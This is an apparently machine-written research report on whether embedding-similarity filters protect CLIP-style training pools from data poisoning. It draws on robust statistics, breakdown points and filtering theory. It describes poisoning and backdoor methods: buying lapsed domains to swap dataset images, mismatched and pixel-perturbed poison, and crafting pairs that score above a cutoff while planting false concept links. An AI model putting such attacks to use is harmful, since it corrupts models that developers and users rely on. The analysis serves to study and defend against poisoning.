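# Can embedding-similarity filters withstand an adversary who controls a tiny fraction of the training data?

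## How similarity filters work and what a poisoner wants

Models that connect pictures with language learn from very large collections of captioned images, most of them from the open web. A program reads through a web archive and pairs each image with its alt-text, the short description that a page's author writes for readers who cannot see the picture. Nobody checks the pairs by hand. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes such raw pairs as "often extremely noisy", with unrelated captions, boilerplate, spam, duplicates and unsafe content. Curators therefore clean the raw collection, known as the pool, before training. They commonly use a similarity filter, in which an existing model scores how well each caption fits its image and the curator drops the pairs that score low.

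Curators adopted this filter to remove pictures and captions that were mismatched by accident. But anyone can put a picture and a caption on the web, including someone who wants the trained model to misbehave. Planting bad training data for that purpose is called data poisoning. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that the automated cleaning in these pipelines is "not intended to be a security mechanism". Does the filter also remove poisoned pairs when the attacker controls perhaps one pair in ten thousand?

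### Contrastive training and the similarity score

The scores usually come from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, or one of its descendants. CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. These lists are called embeddings, and CLIP is trained to give similar things embeddings that lie close together.

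Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders at once on 400 million pairs. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives an N × N table. The N entries on the diagonal belong to the real pairs. The other N² − N entries are wrong pairings, and training adjusts both encoders so that the diagonal entries rise and the rest fall. With their batch size of 32,768, a single step contrasts the real pairs with more than a billion wrong ones. For image i the quantity to minimise is

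loss(i) = −log [ exp(k · s_ii) / Σ_j exp(k · s_ij) ]

where s_ij is the similarity of image i to caption j and k is a scale factor that training also adjusts. The same calculation runs for each caption against all the images, and the two results are averaged together. The loss is small when an image's own caption beats the other captions in the batch. Nothing in the formula tests whether that caption is true. Whatever arrives as a pair counts as a match, and poisoning works through that gap.

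The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Suppose embeddings have three numbers instead of several hundred, and an image has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and its caption (2, −2, 1). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 4 − 2 + 2 = 4. Each vector has length √9 = 3, so the score is 4 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.44. With a cutoff of 0.3, the filter keeps the pair. If the caption's embedding were (2, 1, −2) instead, the sum would be 4 + 1 − 4 = 1 and the score about 0.11, so the filter would remove the pair. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) gives the whole operation as a few lines of code that end by comparing the similarity with 0.3.

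Real matching pairs do not score much higher than a cutoff of 0.3, even though the scale runs up to 1 and 0.3 allows an angle of about 73 degrees. Training rewards the model for scoring the right caption above its rivals, not for reaching any particular value, and the scale factor k magnifies small leads. Radford and colleagues capped k at 100. At that cap, a lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds in favour of a caption by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) scored a collection of captioned photographs with one version of CLIP and found that the genuine pairs centred on a cosine distance (one minus similarity) of about 0.75. A typical genuine pair therefore scored about 0.25 and would have failed a cutoff of 0.3.

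### Cutoffs and scoring models

One of two ways to set the similarity threshold is to fix a number in advance. LAION, a group that builds open datasets, did this for *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021). It dropped everything below 0.3, a value it chose by looking at examples. Its much larger successor, *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), used 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for other languages, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

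The curator can instead choose what share of the pool to keep, which then sets the cutoff. DataComp, a benchmark in which researchers compete to pick the best training set from a shared pool of 12.8 billion pairs, made this approach common. In *DataComp* (2023), Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues got their best results from score filtering when they kept roughly the top 30%. Fang and colleagues later kept only the top 15% of the same pool, using their own scoring model. The cutoff for a given share depends on the scoring model. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), keeping the top 30% of the DataComp pool means a cutoff of 0.281 with the smaller of two OpenAI models, ViT-B/32, and 0.243 with the larger, ViT-L/14, so a score of 0.26 passes only with the larger model.

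The two rules differ less for an attacker than they appear to. With a published cutoff, the attacker knows exactly what score to reach, whereas the cutoff for keeping a fixed share of pairs depends on everyone else's data. But an attacker who controls one pair in ten thousand can barely move that cutoff. Even if all the planted pairs scored above it, they could displace clean pairs amounting to at most 0.01% of the pool.

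The choice of scoring model matters more. LAION used a model that OpenAI had trained on other data, so nothing planted in LAION's pool could affect the scores. But OpenAI also published the model, so an attacker can download it and score a pair before planting it. The alternative is to train the scoring model on the pool itself. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pareek, Oh and Du, 2025) analyses this method. The curator trains a model on the raw pool, uses it to score that same pool, discards the low-scoring pairs and trains again on the rest. An outsider cannot compute these scores exactly in advance, but the planted pairs are now part of the scoring model's training data, and a model that has learned a false association may well score the planted pair as a good match.

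Fang and colleagues trained a separate scoring model on high-quality data. To test how much that quality matters, they started with 10 million good pairs and gradually replaced them with unfiltered web data. Even a small portion of unfiltered data immediately made the models worse filters, although their accuracy at ordinary image recognition declined only slowly. The experiment involved no attacker, but it suggests that a scoring model is more sensitive to its training data than a curator would expect from its benchmark results.

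### The attacker's means

The attacker in this literature is outside the organisation that trains the model. Carlini and Terzis assume someone who can add a small number of pairs to the training set. Earlier attacks on image classifiers needed to corrupt about 1% of the data. For CLIP's training set that would mean a million images or more, which they consider unrealistic, so they study attackers who control 100 to 10,000 times fewer. Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know the architecture or the training settings. The more recent *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who can alter existing pairs as well as add new ones, knows the model's architecture, the sources of the data and all published defences, and can use as much computation as needed on each planted pair. In all three papers, the attacker cannot control the training procedure.

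Getting pairs into a dataset is not hard. Yang and colleagues imagine an attacker who posts them on social media and waits for a crawler to collect them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found a more reliable method in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Large datasets often circulate as lists of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Some addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed, and whoever buys such a domain can choose which images later users receive. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images. They looked for signs that someone had already done this in LAION-400M and a smaller dataset, and found none.

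This route lets the image change after the curator has scored it, while the caption stays fixed in the published list. A good score at collection time therefore doesn't guarantee that the image downloaded for training would also score well. Gadre and colleagues released a cryptographic fingerprint of every image in the DataComp pool so that users could detect such a swap. Without fingerprints, users have to rerun the filter on the data they download.

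If the filter's scoring model and cutoff are both public, the attacker can score each pair in advance and plant only those that pass. If the scoring model is private, the attacker has to estimate the score with another model. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and security researchers generally want a defence to withstand one before they trust it.

### Three aims, and two kinds of planted pair

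The US standards institute, NIST (2023), divides poisoning attacks on machine learning into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning, the last of which requires access to the model itself. Availability poisoning aims to make the model worse overall. Altering one pair in ten thousand is poorly suited to that. A raw web pool already contains a large share of mismatched pairs, and models trained on it still work, so a further 0.01% of random mismatch would have no noticeable effect.

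Targeted poisoning makes the trained model misread one chosen input or concept. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest phrase. An attacker who wants one particular photograph to be classified as a basketball has to move its embedding towards those of captions about basketball. A backdoor makes the model misread any image that carries a chosen trigger. Carlini and Terzis used a small checkerboard patch as the trigger, so that the model would give any picture with the patch pasted on it the attacker's chosen label. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal either attack, because none of the models they poisoned had significantly lower accuracy on clean images.

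The planted pairs come in two kinds, and the difference is crucial for a similarity filter. In a mismatched poison, the caption does not describe the image. Yang and colleagues, for instance, paired photographs of aeroplanes with captions about sheep, so that a search for sheep would bring up aeroplanes. Anyone who looked at such a pair would see the mismatch. The attack depends on that mismatch, because the attacker needs the model to associate two things that do not belong together.

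Poisoned training data can look correct to a human reviewer, as in *Shadowcast* (2024), an attack on models that answer questions about images. Suppose the attacker wants the model to describe pictures of dogs as cats. The attacker takes a photograph of a cat with an accurate caption and changes the pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the image's embedding lies near those of dogs. During training, the model learns to associate dog-like embeddings with text about cats.

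An altered photograph that looks right to a person can still fail the filter, because the filter compares embeddings rather than pictures. If the hidden change affects the scoring model as it does the attacked model, the photograph's embedding may be too far from its caption's to pass. If the change affects only the attacked model, the scoring model embeds the photograph as an ordinary picture of a cat, close to its caption, and the pair passes.

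Accidents are different from both kinds. In the mathematical model of Pareek and colleagues, a bad pair arises when the image and caption are drawn independently at random, so their embeddings tend to disagree. They mention that robust statistics studies corruption by an adversary, but they choose random corruption because it better describes ordinary web data. That choice is reasonable for explaining why filtering improves a dataset, but it leaves out the attacker, who picks the pair on purpose and may pick one with a high score. Li and colleagues write that quality and malicious influence "are different targets".

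### Measuring success

Two common measures of a filter are recall, the share of poisoned pairs it removes, and the false positive rate, the share of clean pairs it removes. In a pool of a million pairs, a poison fraction (ε) of one in ten thousand means 100 poisoned pairs. A filter that removes 90 of these and 50,000 clean pairs has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Ten poisoned pairs remain, about one in every 95,000 pairs left in the pool. Less than 0.2% of the discarded pairs were poisoned.

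Recall means little without the false positive rate. On average, a curator who kept a random 30% of the pool would have a recall and a false positive rate of 70% each, and would leave the poison fraction unchanged. Since the filters in use discard 70% to 90% of their pools, high recall is some evidence of protection only to the extent that it exceeds the share of clean pairs removed.

The last measure, attack success rate, is the share of attempts in which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted how many misclassified the chosen image as intended. For a backdoor, the natural test set is images that carry the trigger. Studies of image search often report a related measure, Hit@K, which is the share of queries for which a target image appears among the first K results. Success rates cannot be inferred from recall,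 because an attack can work even if only a few poisoned pairs survive the filter. Some targeted attacks have worked with three planted pairs in three million. A low success rate after filtering does not show by itself that the filter worked, because the attack may have been weak to begin with. The rate needs to be compared with that of a model trained on the same poisoned pool without the filter.

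## What contamination models and breakdown points guarantee

Statisticians have studied corrupted data since the 1960s. Their theorems bound the damage an adversary can cause, given an assumption about what the adversary may do. These bounds are reassuring when an attacker controls one pair in ten thousand, but they apply to summaries of the whole dataset, such as an average or a cutoff, which an attacker rarely wants to change.

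### From chance mismatch to a strong adversary

A contamination model formally specifies which part of the data may be bad and how that part is chosen. In the mildest model, the bad pairs are mismatched by chance rather than by an adversary, as Pareek and colleagues assume in their theorem about filtering.

The statistician Peter Huber proposed a harsher model in 1964. The data come from the mixture

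(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the clean distribution and Q is any distribution the adversary likes. Each pair comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q otherwise. Chance mismatch is the special case in which Q combines images and captions at random. Huber's adversary could instead choose a Q made up entirely of high-scoring pairs. This adversary still has two handicaps: they choose Q without seeing the clean sample, and they can add data but not remove any.

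The strong contamination model lifts both restrictions. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines it as one in which the adversary inspects all n samples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. In an intermediate model, the adversary can change the distribution by up to ε in total variation distance, which includes removing data as well as adding it, but cannot see the actual sample. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) notes that this intermediate model allows strictly more than Huber's mixture.

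An attacker who posts captioned pictures and waits for a crawler only adds data, so Huber's model fits well. An attacker who buys lapsed domains can first read the published list of addresses and then replace images already in the dataset. This attack requires the strong contamination model, although the attacker can replace only what the purchased domains used to host. A guarantee proved for strong contamination covers both attackers.

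For simple estimates, the extra power makes little difference. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) compares three adversaries who try to shift a median. One who knows the sample in advance affects the error rate no more than one who knows nothing. The most powerful of the three increases the possible shift in rank from about ε/2 to ε, but both are tiny when ε is one in ten thousand.

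### Breakdown points

The most common measure of resistance to bad data is the breakdown point, which Frank Hampel introduced in his 1968 thesis. David Donoho and Huber gave it a simple form for finite samples in 1983. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) uses a version in which the breakdown point is the smallest fraction k/n such that altering k of the n observations can push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value.

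The measurements 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean and median of 4. Their trimmed mean, which here drops the smallest and largest values and averages the rest, is also 4. If the 6 becomes 6,000, the mean jumps to about 1,203, while the median and the trimmed mean stay at 4. If the 5 also becomes 5,000, the trimmed mean rises to 1,669, but the median is still 4. Making the median arbitrarily large requires replacing a third value.

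A single bad observation can move the mean arbitrarily far. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, put the mean's breakdown point at 1/(N + 1), because their adversary adds one observation to N good ones. In large samples, the median has a breakdown point of 1/2, and a trimmed mean has a breakdown point equal to the share it trims from each end. A trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom 10% therefore tolerates just under 10% bad data.

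If shifting every observation by some amount always shifts the estimate by the same amount, the estimator's breakdown point cannot exceed 1/2, because once half of the observations are bad, there is no way to tell which half is real. An estimator that always returns 7 does not shift with the data and has a breakdown point of 1, so a high breakdown point is valuable only if the estimate is also useful.

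### Breakdown for bounded scores

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so no average or quantile of similarity scores can move arbitrarily far. The definition of the breakdown point, taken literally, is therefore uninformative here. Davies and Gather observe that knowing the range of possible values is enough to obtain a breakdown point of 1.

Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, replied that his original definition had allowed for this, and that he had been thinking of correlations when he wrote it. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points* gives a general version, in which an estimate breaks down when no closed, bounded region strictly inside the permitted range contains every value the adversary can produce. A cosine therefore breaks down only if the adversary can push it arbitrarily close to −1 or 1.

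Reaching the very edge is a demanding criterion, and a correlation can become useless much earlier. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data*, therefore ask how much contamination can turn a perfect correlation into one that is zero or negative. Their case is close to that of embeddings, because the ordinary correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's mean. A single distant outlier can change it from 0.9 to −0.9. They limit the damage by first passing every value through a bounded, symmetric function ψ whose largest absolute value is M. The breakdown point is then

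Var(ψ) / (Var(ψ) + M²)

If ψ keeps only the sign of each value, the variance and M² are both 1 and the breakdown point is 1/2. If ψ is unbounded, M is infinite and the breakdown point is zero.

Breakdown points depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Hampel recalls an unpublished 1978 thesis by Yves-Laurent Grize, who found breakdown points of 0.29, 0.25 and 0.21 for three rank correlations under one set of assumptions, but 1 for two of them under another. Unlike these correlations, the cosine that a similarity filter computes for a pair depends only on that pair's two embeddings. An attacker who plants a pair chooses the whole picture and the whole caption, so there is no clean majority of observations for a robust formula to rely on.

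The most practical redefinition of the breakdown point first sets how much movement would matter. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines it as the smallest share of the data that someone must change to move an estimate by that amount. This definition works for both bounded and unbounded quantities, and it shows that the mean's reputation for fragility comes from unbounded data. Suppose the average similarity score in a pool is 0.25. To lower it to zero, an attacker would have to add pairs that score −1 until they made up a fifth of the pool. With 0.01% of the pool, the attacker can lower the average by only 0.000125.

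An average direction is more fragile. Embeddings scaled to length 1 are points on a sphere, and *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"* explains that the breakdown point of their average direction depends on how spread out they are. It can be close to 1/2 if the points are concentrated and arbitrarily small if they are dispersed. Dispersed points nearly cancel out in the average, so a few planted points can determine its direction.

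### Moving the cutoff or getting over it

A filter that keeps the top 30% of a pool sets its cutoff at the 70th percentile of the scores. *When large n is not enough* (2015) explains that the breakdown point of the p-th quantile is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the breakdown point of this cutoff is 30%. An attacker with 0.01% of the pool has 1/3,000 of that share.

A breakdown point does not say how far the cutoff moves before it breaks down. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, supply the missing numbers. They study conformal prediction, which takes a quantile of a model's past errors to put an error band around its new predictions. The calculation is the same for similarity scores. If the filter keeps a share α of a pool contaminated under Huber's model, its cutoff lies between two quantiles of the clean scores:

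(1 − α − ε)/(1 − ε) and (1 − α)/(1 − ε)

The cutoff is highest when every planted pair scores above it. The planted pairs then take up ε of the α places, which leaves α − ε for clean pairs, and the cutoff has to rise to shut out the rest. It is lowest when every planted pair scores below it. For a filter that keeps the top 30%, the limits are:

| Poison fraction | Lowest possible cutoff (clean percentile) | Highest possible cutoff (clean percentile) |
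|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 69.997 | 70.007 |
| 1% | 69.7 | 70.7 |
| 10% | 66.7 | 77.8 |
| 30% | 57.1 | 100 |

An attacker who controls 30% of the pool can fill every place with planted pairs, which is the breakdown point, but one who controls 0.01% can barely move the cutoff. If each band of scores 0.01 wide near the cutoff contains 5% of the clean pairs, the second attacker can raise the cutoff by about 0.000014. To move it by 0.01 in either direction, they would have to replace about 5% of the pool, 500 times what they control.

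This robustness gives the curator very little protection, because the attacker doesn't need to move the cutoff, only to plant pairs that score above it. A fixed cutoff of 0.3 has a breakdown point of 1, like the estimator that always returns 7, but any pair that scores 0.31 still passes. If all the planted pairs pass a filter that keeps 30% of the pool, the poison fraction rises from 0.01% to about 0.033%.

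Some bad data looks like good data even when nobody planted it. Werner (2024), in *Robust Statistics meets elicitability*, simulated measurement errors, drawing 95% from a normal distribution and 5% from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. Those are easy to recognise and trim, but many Cauchy values are moderate, and Werner points out that nobody can distinguish these "innocently looking" values from normal ones. An attacker who can compute the filter's scores in advance can keep every planted pair in the moderate range.

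The quantile limits also assume that the scoring model is fixed. If the curator trains it on the contaminated pool, the scores themselves can change. Zhang and colleagues handle this by assuming that the learning method is stable, meaning that changing k of n training examples changes the prediction for any input by at most Lk/n, for some constant L. They calculate L for a simple regularised linear model.

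Contrastive models do not seem stable enough for such a bound to help. Some targeted attacks succeeded with three planted pairs in three million. If those pairs changed even one similarity by 0.1, L would have to be at least 100,000. For a poison fraction of one in ten thousand, the bound would then allow a change of 10, but two cosine similarities can never differ by more than 2.

### Outliers that look normal one at a time

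Robust averaging is much harder for embeddings, which have several hundred dimensions, than for a single number such as a cutoff. For example, clean data might follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution in d dimensions, with independent coordinates that each have mean 0 and variance 1. A point's squared distance from the centre is then the sum of d squared coordinates, which average 1 each, so its distance is about √d. For d = 512 that is about 22.6, and nearly all points lie between 20 and 25 from the centre.

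Suppose clean embeddings have 512 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so that a typical one lies about √512, or 22.6, from the average. A filter that removes distant points has to allow distances of up to about 25, or it would discard much of the clean data. The adversary can therefore place every planted point 22.6 from the average in the same direction, where each is as far out as a typical clean point. Diakonikolas and Kane show that together these points shift the average by ε√d, where ε is the fraction of the data the adversary controls and d is the number of dimensions. The shift is about 0.23 standard deviations when the adversary controls 1% of the data and about 0.002 when it controls 0.01%.

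The obvious generalisations of the median do no better in the worst case. The median of each coordinate, taken separately, may be off by about ε, and across d coordinates these errors combine to about ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can be off by as much, even though its breakdown point is 1/2, the best possible. The breakdown point only measures how much contamination it takes to move an estimate arbitrarily far, and this adversary needs only a modest shift. *On the breakdown point of transport-based quantiles* (Avella-Medina and González-Sanz, 2024) proves that another median for vectors has a breakdown point of 1/2, but this does not rule out such a shift either.

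Rejecting outliers and averaging the rest can fail even by the breakdown criterion. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, found that various estimators of this kind have breakdown points of at most 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions. With 512 dimensions that is about 0.2%, so an adversary who controls 1% of the data can move such an estimate arbitrarily far.

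The Tukey median, a point that is central from every direction at once, was already known to avoid the factor √d. Its error is of order ε in any number of dimensions, but computing it is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for embeddings. According to Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, every method known before 2016 had either a running time that grew exponentially with the dimension or an error that grew with it. In 1997 Huber complained that the proposed techniques seemed unable to handle even 2,000 observations of 50 variables. Two groups, one including Diakonikolas, Kamath and Kane, found efficient methods in 2016.

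### How spectral filtering finds them

Points that look ordinary one at a time can still stretch the data as a group. Suppose a share ε of the points shifts the average by δ in some direction. On average, those points must lie at least δ/ε out in that direction, so they add at least

ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance there. In the example with 512 dimensions and 1% of planted points, δ is 0.23 and the added variance is about 5. Clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction, so a direction with a variance of about 6 is conspicuous.

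Spectral filtering looks for such directions. The algorithm computes the covariance matrix of the data and finds its top eigenvector, which is the direction with the largest variance. If the variance there is close to that of clean data, the average must be nearly right and the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it removes the points that lie farthest out in that direction and starts again. It inevitably removes some clean points too, but in the version that Diakonikolas and Kane present for Gaussian data, more than two thirds of the points removed in each round are bad, so the data become steadily cleaner.

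Diakonikolas and Kane say that only "consequential outliers" matter, meaning those that can move the average significantly, so the method does not try to remove every bad point. If the adversary scatters planted points in random directions, they may be impossible to tell from clean ones, but their effects on the average mostly cancel. This goal is sensible for someone who wants an average, but a curator who wants to remove a planted pair needs more, because the pair may do harm without moving the average at all.

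The smallest achievable error in the average depends on what one assumes about the clean data. If the variance is at most σ² in every direction and nothing more is known, that error is of order σ√ε. An adversary can place a share ε of the points at a distance of σ/√ε from the clean mean, which shifts the average by σ√ε and adds only σ² to the variance. Clean data could contain such a tail, so the planted points do not look suspicious.

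Gaussian data have much thinner tails, so efficient algorithms reach an error of order ε√log(1/ε). No method can get below order ε, even with unlimited data and against Huber's weaker adversary, because two Gaussians whose centres are about ε apart overlap almost completely, and the adversary can fill in the difference so that both fit the data equally well. The table gives these rates for data with a standard deviation of 1, omitting constant factors.

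| Clean data and method | Order of the error | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, removing distant points (d = 512) | ε√d | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| Bounded variance, spectral filtering | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian, spectral filtering | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Gaussian, theoretical limit | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Spectral filtering helps a lot at 1% contamination but hardly matters at 0.01%, where even the crude method is off by only 0.002. The planted points are also much harder to detect at 0.01%. In the 512-dimensional example, they raise the variance in their direction from 1 to about 1.05. The variance of real embeddings already differs between directions, so a 5% increase would not stand out.

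The guarantee for Gaussian data also requires on the order of d/ε² samples. For 512 dimensions, that is about 5 million samples at 1% contamination and 51 billion at 0.01%. The latter is roughly the number of candidate pairs from which LAION-5B was selected. With fewer samples, the ordinary sampling error of an average, about √(d/n), is larger than the attacker's effect.

### An average hardly registers one target

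These results extend from averages to trained models. Most training methods minimize average loss, and Diakonikolas and Kane explain that a robust way of computing averages can serve as a building block for doing this despite bad data. The guarantee still concerns the loss averaged over the clean distribution.

Lecué and Lerasle show that if |O| of the N examples are bad, they can change the measured error rate of any classifier by at most 2|O|/N, which is 0.02 percentage points for a poison fraction of one in ten thousand. This holds without any filter, because each example can add at most one error. But Lecué and Lerasle caution that minimising the number of errors directly is computationally infeasible. In practice people minimise smoother losses, and when such a loss has no upper limit, a single bad example can do great damage.

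CLIP's contrastive loss has an upper limit, but it is high. With the scale factor capped at 100 and a batch of 32,768 pairs, the loss for one image cannot exceed about 210. If 0.01% of the pairs reached that maximum, their own terms would add only about 0.02 to the average loss. For comparison, a model that had learned nothing and gave every caption in the batch the same score would have a loss of about 10.4.

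So an attacker with 0.01% of the data can shift a robust average only slightly. But targeted poisoning can succeed by causing a single wrong answer. A model that misclassifies one photograph and gets a million others right has an error rate of about one in a million, well within any of the bounds above. A backdoor may add nothing to the average error on clean data, because clean data doesn't contain the trigger.

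The poison fraction can be misleading because it is measured over the whole pool. If an attacker with 100 pairs in a pool of a million aims all of them at a concept that appears in 150 clean pairs, they control 40% of the pairs for that concept. If the concept appears in 80 clean pairs, they hold the majority and could control even a median taken over those pairs. With a backdoor, every training image that carries the trigger may come from the attacker. The poison fraction among those images is then 100%, which exceeds the breakdown point of any estimator that responds to the data.

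## What a score threshold can remove in principle

A bound on an average does not show whether a similarity filter removes the planted pairs themselves. The closest theoretical result is from Pareek and colleagues, who proved that filtering limits the damage from mismatched pairs even when the scoring model was trained on the same unfiltered data. Their proof assumes random mismatches, which suits ordinary web data but not an attacker who chooses the pairs. The score distributions in their model help show how this difference weakens the filter's protection.

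### Random mismatches in a linear model

In the model, each image and each caption expresses a mixture of r hidden concepts. A list of r numbers gives the amount of each concept, z for the image and z̃ for the caption. The data that the learner sees are longer lists:

x = Uz + noise, x̃ = Ũz̃ + noise

The fixed matrices U and Ũ map concepts to something like pixels and words. Each pair is clean with probability η, so η is the share of clean pairs in the pool. In a clean pair, z̃ = z. Otherwise, z and z̃ are independent draws from the same normal distribution.

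The learner must recover the directions in x and x̃ that carry the concepts. It has one linear encoder for images and one for captions, and it scores a pair by the inner product of the two embeddings, without first scaling them to length 1 as CLIP does. The contrastive loss is also linear, so the best encoders have an exact formula. The learner averages x x̃ᵀ over all n pairs to get a matrix of how strongly each image coordinate is associated with each caption coordinate. It then keeps the matrix's r strongest components.

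Every clean pair adds the same pattern to this table on average, while random mismatches average out to zero. The pattern therefore has strength η, and the random error in the table is about 1/√n. The learner's error is the ratio of the two,

1/(η√n)

leaving out factors for the dimensions and the noise. Pareek and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. If a quarter of the pairs are clean, the error is four times what it would be in a fully clean pool of the same size, and making up for that takes 16 times as many pairs.

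With filtering, the curator trains the scoring model on one half of the pool and the final encoders on those pairs in the other half that score above a cutoff θ. Splitting the pool is a convenience for the proof, since it keeps the scoring model independent of the pairs it scores. With the best cutoff, the error is at most about the smaller of

1/√(ηn) and r/√n

The first expression is smaller when η is above roughly 1/r². With a quarter of the pairs clean, it is twice the error on clean data instead of four times. Below 1/r², the second expression is smaller, and the error no longer depends on η. Both results require n to be larger than about 1/η². The best cutoff depends on n and η, so a curator who doesn't know the clean share cannot calculate it directly.

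The filter works because clean and mismatched pairs have different scores. If the scoring model uses the true U and Ũ and there is almost no noise, the score is z · z̃. For a clean pair, this is a sum of r squares, with mean r and variance 2r. For a random mismatch, it is a sum of r products of unrelated numbers, with mean 0 and variance r. With r = 16, clean scores centre on 16 with a standard deviation of 5.7, and mismatched scores centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 4. A cutoff of 8 then removes about 5% of the clean pairs and 97.6% of the mismatched ones, so about seven of every 300 random mismatches would pass.

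A scoring model trained on the raw pool approaches this ideal as the pool grows. The random mismatches cancel, so they only weaken the pattern by the factor η. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number does not change how the pairs rank.

Pareek and colleagues checked the rates on 10 million simulated pairs with r = 4, lowering η in ten steps from 1 to 0.001. Without a filter, the error grew in proportion to 1/η. With a cutoff of 0, it grew like 1/√η and then levelled off. Both curves departed from the theory at the smallest values of η, where the pool was too small for the theorems to apply. The simulated data came from the model, so the experiment confirms the algebra but does not test how well the model describes real images or an attack.

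### Why some wrong pairs help

The levelling off is surprising because even a perfect filter would not achieve it. Removing every mismatch would leave ηn clean pairs and an error of 1/√(ηn), which keeps growing as η shrinks. The imperfect filter does better because some of the mismatches it lets through are useful.

If a scraper attaches a caption about a dog in a garden to a photograph of a different dog on a beach, the pair is wrong, but a model can still learn something about dogs from it. In the linear model, a random mismatch scores high only if its image and caption happen to have similar concepts. Over many such pairs, the shared concepts reinforce the correct pattern. The disagreements cancel because images strong in one concept are paired equally often with captions strong and weak in any other concept. When clean pairs are rare, these near-matches make up most of the kept data,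 and there are enough of them to learn from.

An attacker can prevent the cancellation. An example derived for this report uses the same model with r = 16 and a cutoff of 8. The attacker plants an image with 3 units of concept 1 and 2 of concept 2, and gives it a caption with 3 units of concept 1 and 2 of concept 3. Their only shared concept gives a score of 3 × 3 = 9, so the pair passes. The pair also adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the false link between concept 2 in images and concept 3 in captions. Every planted pair adds to this link with the same sign, so the contributions accumulate. A higher cutoff would not solve the problem, because the score measures only total agreement and the attacker can increase the shared part while keeping the same mismatch.

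The theorem's error measure would also miss much of this harm because it evaluates the concept directions learned for images and captions separately. Pareek and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the alignment between the two. A model could find all 16 concepts in both images and captions, link each image concept to the wrong caption concept, and still have an error of zero. Attackers use mismatched poison to create such false links.

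In another respect, the linear model makes the attack look too weak. Its learner averages over the whole pool, so if one pair in ten thousand is planted, the false link has a strength of about 0.0004, compared with about 1 for a true link in a mostly clean pool. Learners that try to fit every training example behave differently. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define a classifier's memorization capacity as how much it can memorise about inputs that never occur in ordinary data without changing its answers on those that do. Even a linear classifier has some of this capacity if the ordinary data leave some of its dimensions unused, and a trigger can occupy one of those. In that setting, they prove that a backdoor succeeds once there are enough planted examples. The required number does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the poison fraction can be arbitrarily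 small. A curator therefore has to consider both the number of planted pairs that survive a filter and their share of the data.

### How far a cutoff can beat random removal

One limit holds for any attack and any scoring model. A filter with cutoff t removes every pair that scores t or less. Its recall is the probability that a poisoned pair scores t or less, and its false positive rate is the probability that a clean pair does. These are probabilities of the same event under two distributions. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event, so

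recall − false positive rate ≤ TV(poisoned scores, clean scores)

The inequality is standard and appears often in research on detecting machine-generated material, but its application to similarity filters is derived here. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) states that a detector's two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV at any threshold. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), which discusses images, traces the inequality to Le Cam's lemma. A related bound limits how well any detector can rank human and machine-generated text, and *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) constructs a case that reaches this bound exactly.

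Suppose that clean and poisoned scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the filter keeps the top 30% of clean pairs, so its false positive rate is 70%. The table, also calculated for this report, shows what the limit means for 300 planted pairs.

| Average poisoned score compared with clean pairs | TV | Recall | Planted pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations lower | 0.68 | 99.4% | 2 |
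| 1 standard deviation lower | 0.38 | 93.6% | 19 |
| Half a standard deviation lower | 0.20 | 84.7% | 46 |
| Equal | 0 | 70% | 90 |
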